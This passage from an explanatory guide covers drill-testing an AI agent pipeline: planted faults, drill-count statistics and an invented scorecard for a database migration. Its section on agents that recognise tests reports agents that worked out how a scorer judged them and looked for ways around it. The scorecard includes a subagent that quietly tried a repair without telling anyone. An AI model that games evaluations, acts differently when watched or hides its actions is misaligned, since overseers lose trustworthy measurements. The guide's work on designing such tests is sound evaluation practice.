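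None of these experiments involved language models, and a model's attention doesn't wander the way a person's does. Planted faults might help the engineers at the end of the pipeline stay in practice, but for the agents they are mainly useful for measurement.

### A test procedure

1. Build a safe copy. Use invented customer records and a database that the agents can really delete. If a test must run in the live system, a separate piece of software should block the harmful action whatever the agents do.

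2. Plant known faults of every severity and type. Vary which subagent can find the fault, when it appears and how much time is left. Include runs with no fault, to count false alarms, and runs with old or duplicate reports, to see whether the orchestrator disrupts good work.

3. Trace each fault through all seven steps, from detection to confirmation. The test software should give the fault a number that the agents can't see, and record the time at which each step succeeds. This shows whether a missed fault was never found, never sent, or lost in one of the other ways agents lose warnings.

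4. Run a control without the warning. Start from the same saved state and withhold the message, as Zeng and colleagues did. If subagent 2 happens to crash before it deletes anything, the records survive and the pipeline deserves no credit.

5. Vary the load and the number of false warnings separately. A tester could send 5 or 20 warnings an hour, and put 0, 10 or 40 false ones before the true one. That makes six combinations, or 360 runs at 60 each. Adding runs with harmless text in place of the false warnings would help separate distrust from clutter.

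6. Replay past incidents with live agents. Restore the state from shortly before the incident and let the new pipeline respond, because replaying old logs tests only the filters. Keep some incidents out of development, because designers tend to fix exactly the cases they know.

7. Sample the warnings that filters have suppressed. Suppose filters suppressed 2,000 last month, and a reviewer finds nothing critical in a random 100. Up to 3% of the total, or about 60 warnings, could still have been critical. It is better to read every suppressed warning about something irreversible, which might be 80 of them, and take a random sample of the rest.

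8. Test the people and the halt order. Page the engineer at night with a realistic message, and measure the time until somebody accepts responsibility. Then stop a running agent and check that its commands have stopped too.

Frequent drills also reduce attention to real warnings. An engineer who gets three test pages a week may start to assume that the next page is a test. An orchestrator with a record of earlier drills may make the same assumption, so each drill should start with a fresh context.

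### How many drills are enough

A pipeline that handles all 60 critical drills correctly may still miss some critical faults. If it missed 5% of them, it would have a 4.6% chance of passing every drill (0.95 to the 60th power). If it missed 2%, the chance would be 30%.

To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, solve (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *m* is the miss rate and *n* is the number of independent drills. The answer is close to 3 divided by *n*:

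| Drills without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With one miss in 60 drills, the limit rises to nearly 8%. If the 60 drills cover five types of fault equally, each type has had only 12, and the pipeline could be missing up to 22% of any one type.

The drills must also be independent. Suppose a tester writes six scenarios and runs each ten times. If each scenario nearly always ends the same way, the 60 runs provide little more information than six, and the limit is about 39%. New scenarios therefore add much more information than repeats, although a few repeats show how much results vary.

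Comparing two versions of a pipeline takes even more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a change has cut the miss rate from 10% to 5%, a tester needs about 435 drills of each version. Running the same scenarios on both reduces that number somewhat. Agents can do hundreds of drills overnight, which hospitals and airports can't. But it isn't practical to page an engineer 300 times, so estimates for the human steps will stay rough.

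These limits apply only to faults like the planted ones. Repeating a drill with incomplete backups, however many times, doesn't show how the pipeline handles a fault the tester didn't think of.

### Agents that recognize a test

An agent that realizes it is in a drill may be more careful than usual, or may decide that the warning doesn't matter because the data isn't real. Either reaction would make the drill's results misleading. The agents on OpenAI's message board had worked out from a published paper how a scorer might judge them, and looked for ways around it.

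Airports have years of experience testing screeners who know that some threats are planted. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real forbidden objects through security.

Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the planted images gave some measure of screening skill. But screeners found only 79% of the objects in covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners sometimes recognize them. Detection of planted images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images too often. They recommend replacing the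 images that nearly everyone finds.

They also found that moderately reliable comparisons between individual screeners required about 100 images per screener, and highly reliable ones required several hundred. A team that wants to rank subagents or models by drill results should expect to need a similar number of test cases for each one.

Testers can also test AI agents covertly. They can build drills from saved states of real jobs, with realistic names and amounts. They can also occasionally plant a fault in live work, with a reliable hold to stop it from taking effect, and compare the results with those from ordinary drills. A large gap would suggest that the agents can tell drills from live work, or that the drills are too easy.

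Testers should also search the transcripts for remarks about being tested, and report those drills separately. If agents mention a test in 20 of 60 drills without a failure, the other 40 support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 7% instead of 5%. The search finds only suspicions that agents write down, so the true number of drills in which they suspected a test may be higher.

### A scorecard for the database migration

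Suppose a tester runs 60 drills with critical faults, each with four minutes left, and 240 with minor faults. The results below are invented. Precision is measured in live work, because in drills it depends mainly on how many faults the tester plants.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Critical faults that produced a warning | 95% | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| Critical faults stopped before the point of no return | 98% | 51 of 60 (85%) |
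| Minor faults handled before the job ended | 90% | 234 of 240 (97.5%) |
| All faults handled in time | 95% | 285 of 300 (95%) |
| Median time from first evidence to delivery, critical | 1 minute | 40 seconds |
| Median time from first evidence to action, critical | 2 minutes | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| High-priority warnings in live work that were right | 50% | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Orchestrator's handling time in its busiest ten minutes | 8 minutes | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
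| Pages to the engineer per night | 2 | 1 |
| Critical warnings in a sample of 100 suppressed ones | 0 | 0 |

The pipeline misses its most important target because it loses the records in nine of 60 critical drills. Given the sample size, the true failure rate could be as high as 25%. The pipeline meets every other target, with a recall of 97% and an overall rate of 95%.

The agents mentioned a test in six of the critical drills, and the pipeline stopped all six faults in time. Excluding those drills, it stopped 45 of 54 faults in time (83%).

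Tracing the nine failures shows where to start:

| What went wrong | Drills |
|---|---|
| Subagent 5 didn't find the gap | 1 |
| Subagent 5 tried to repair the backup and told nobody | 1 |
| Software gave the warning a medium priority | 1 |
| The orchestrator read the warning but didn't connect it with the deletion | 4 |
| The orchestrator acted too late | 2 |

A more sensitive monitor could have helped with at most the first two failures. Four of the other seven happened because the orchestrator didn't recognize why the backup mattered, so the designers should first check whether the software had added the deletion and its deadline to the warning. Blocking the deletion until the backup check passes would be better still, because it could have prevented all nine failures if the check counted the records correctly. The designers should then test the changed pipeline on new scenarios, because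 they based the changes on the old ones.
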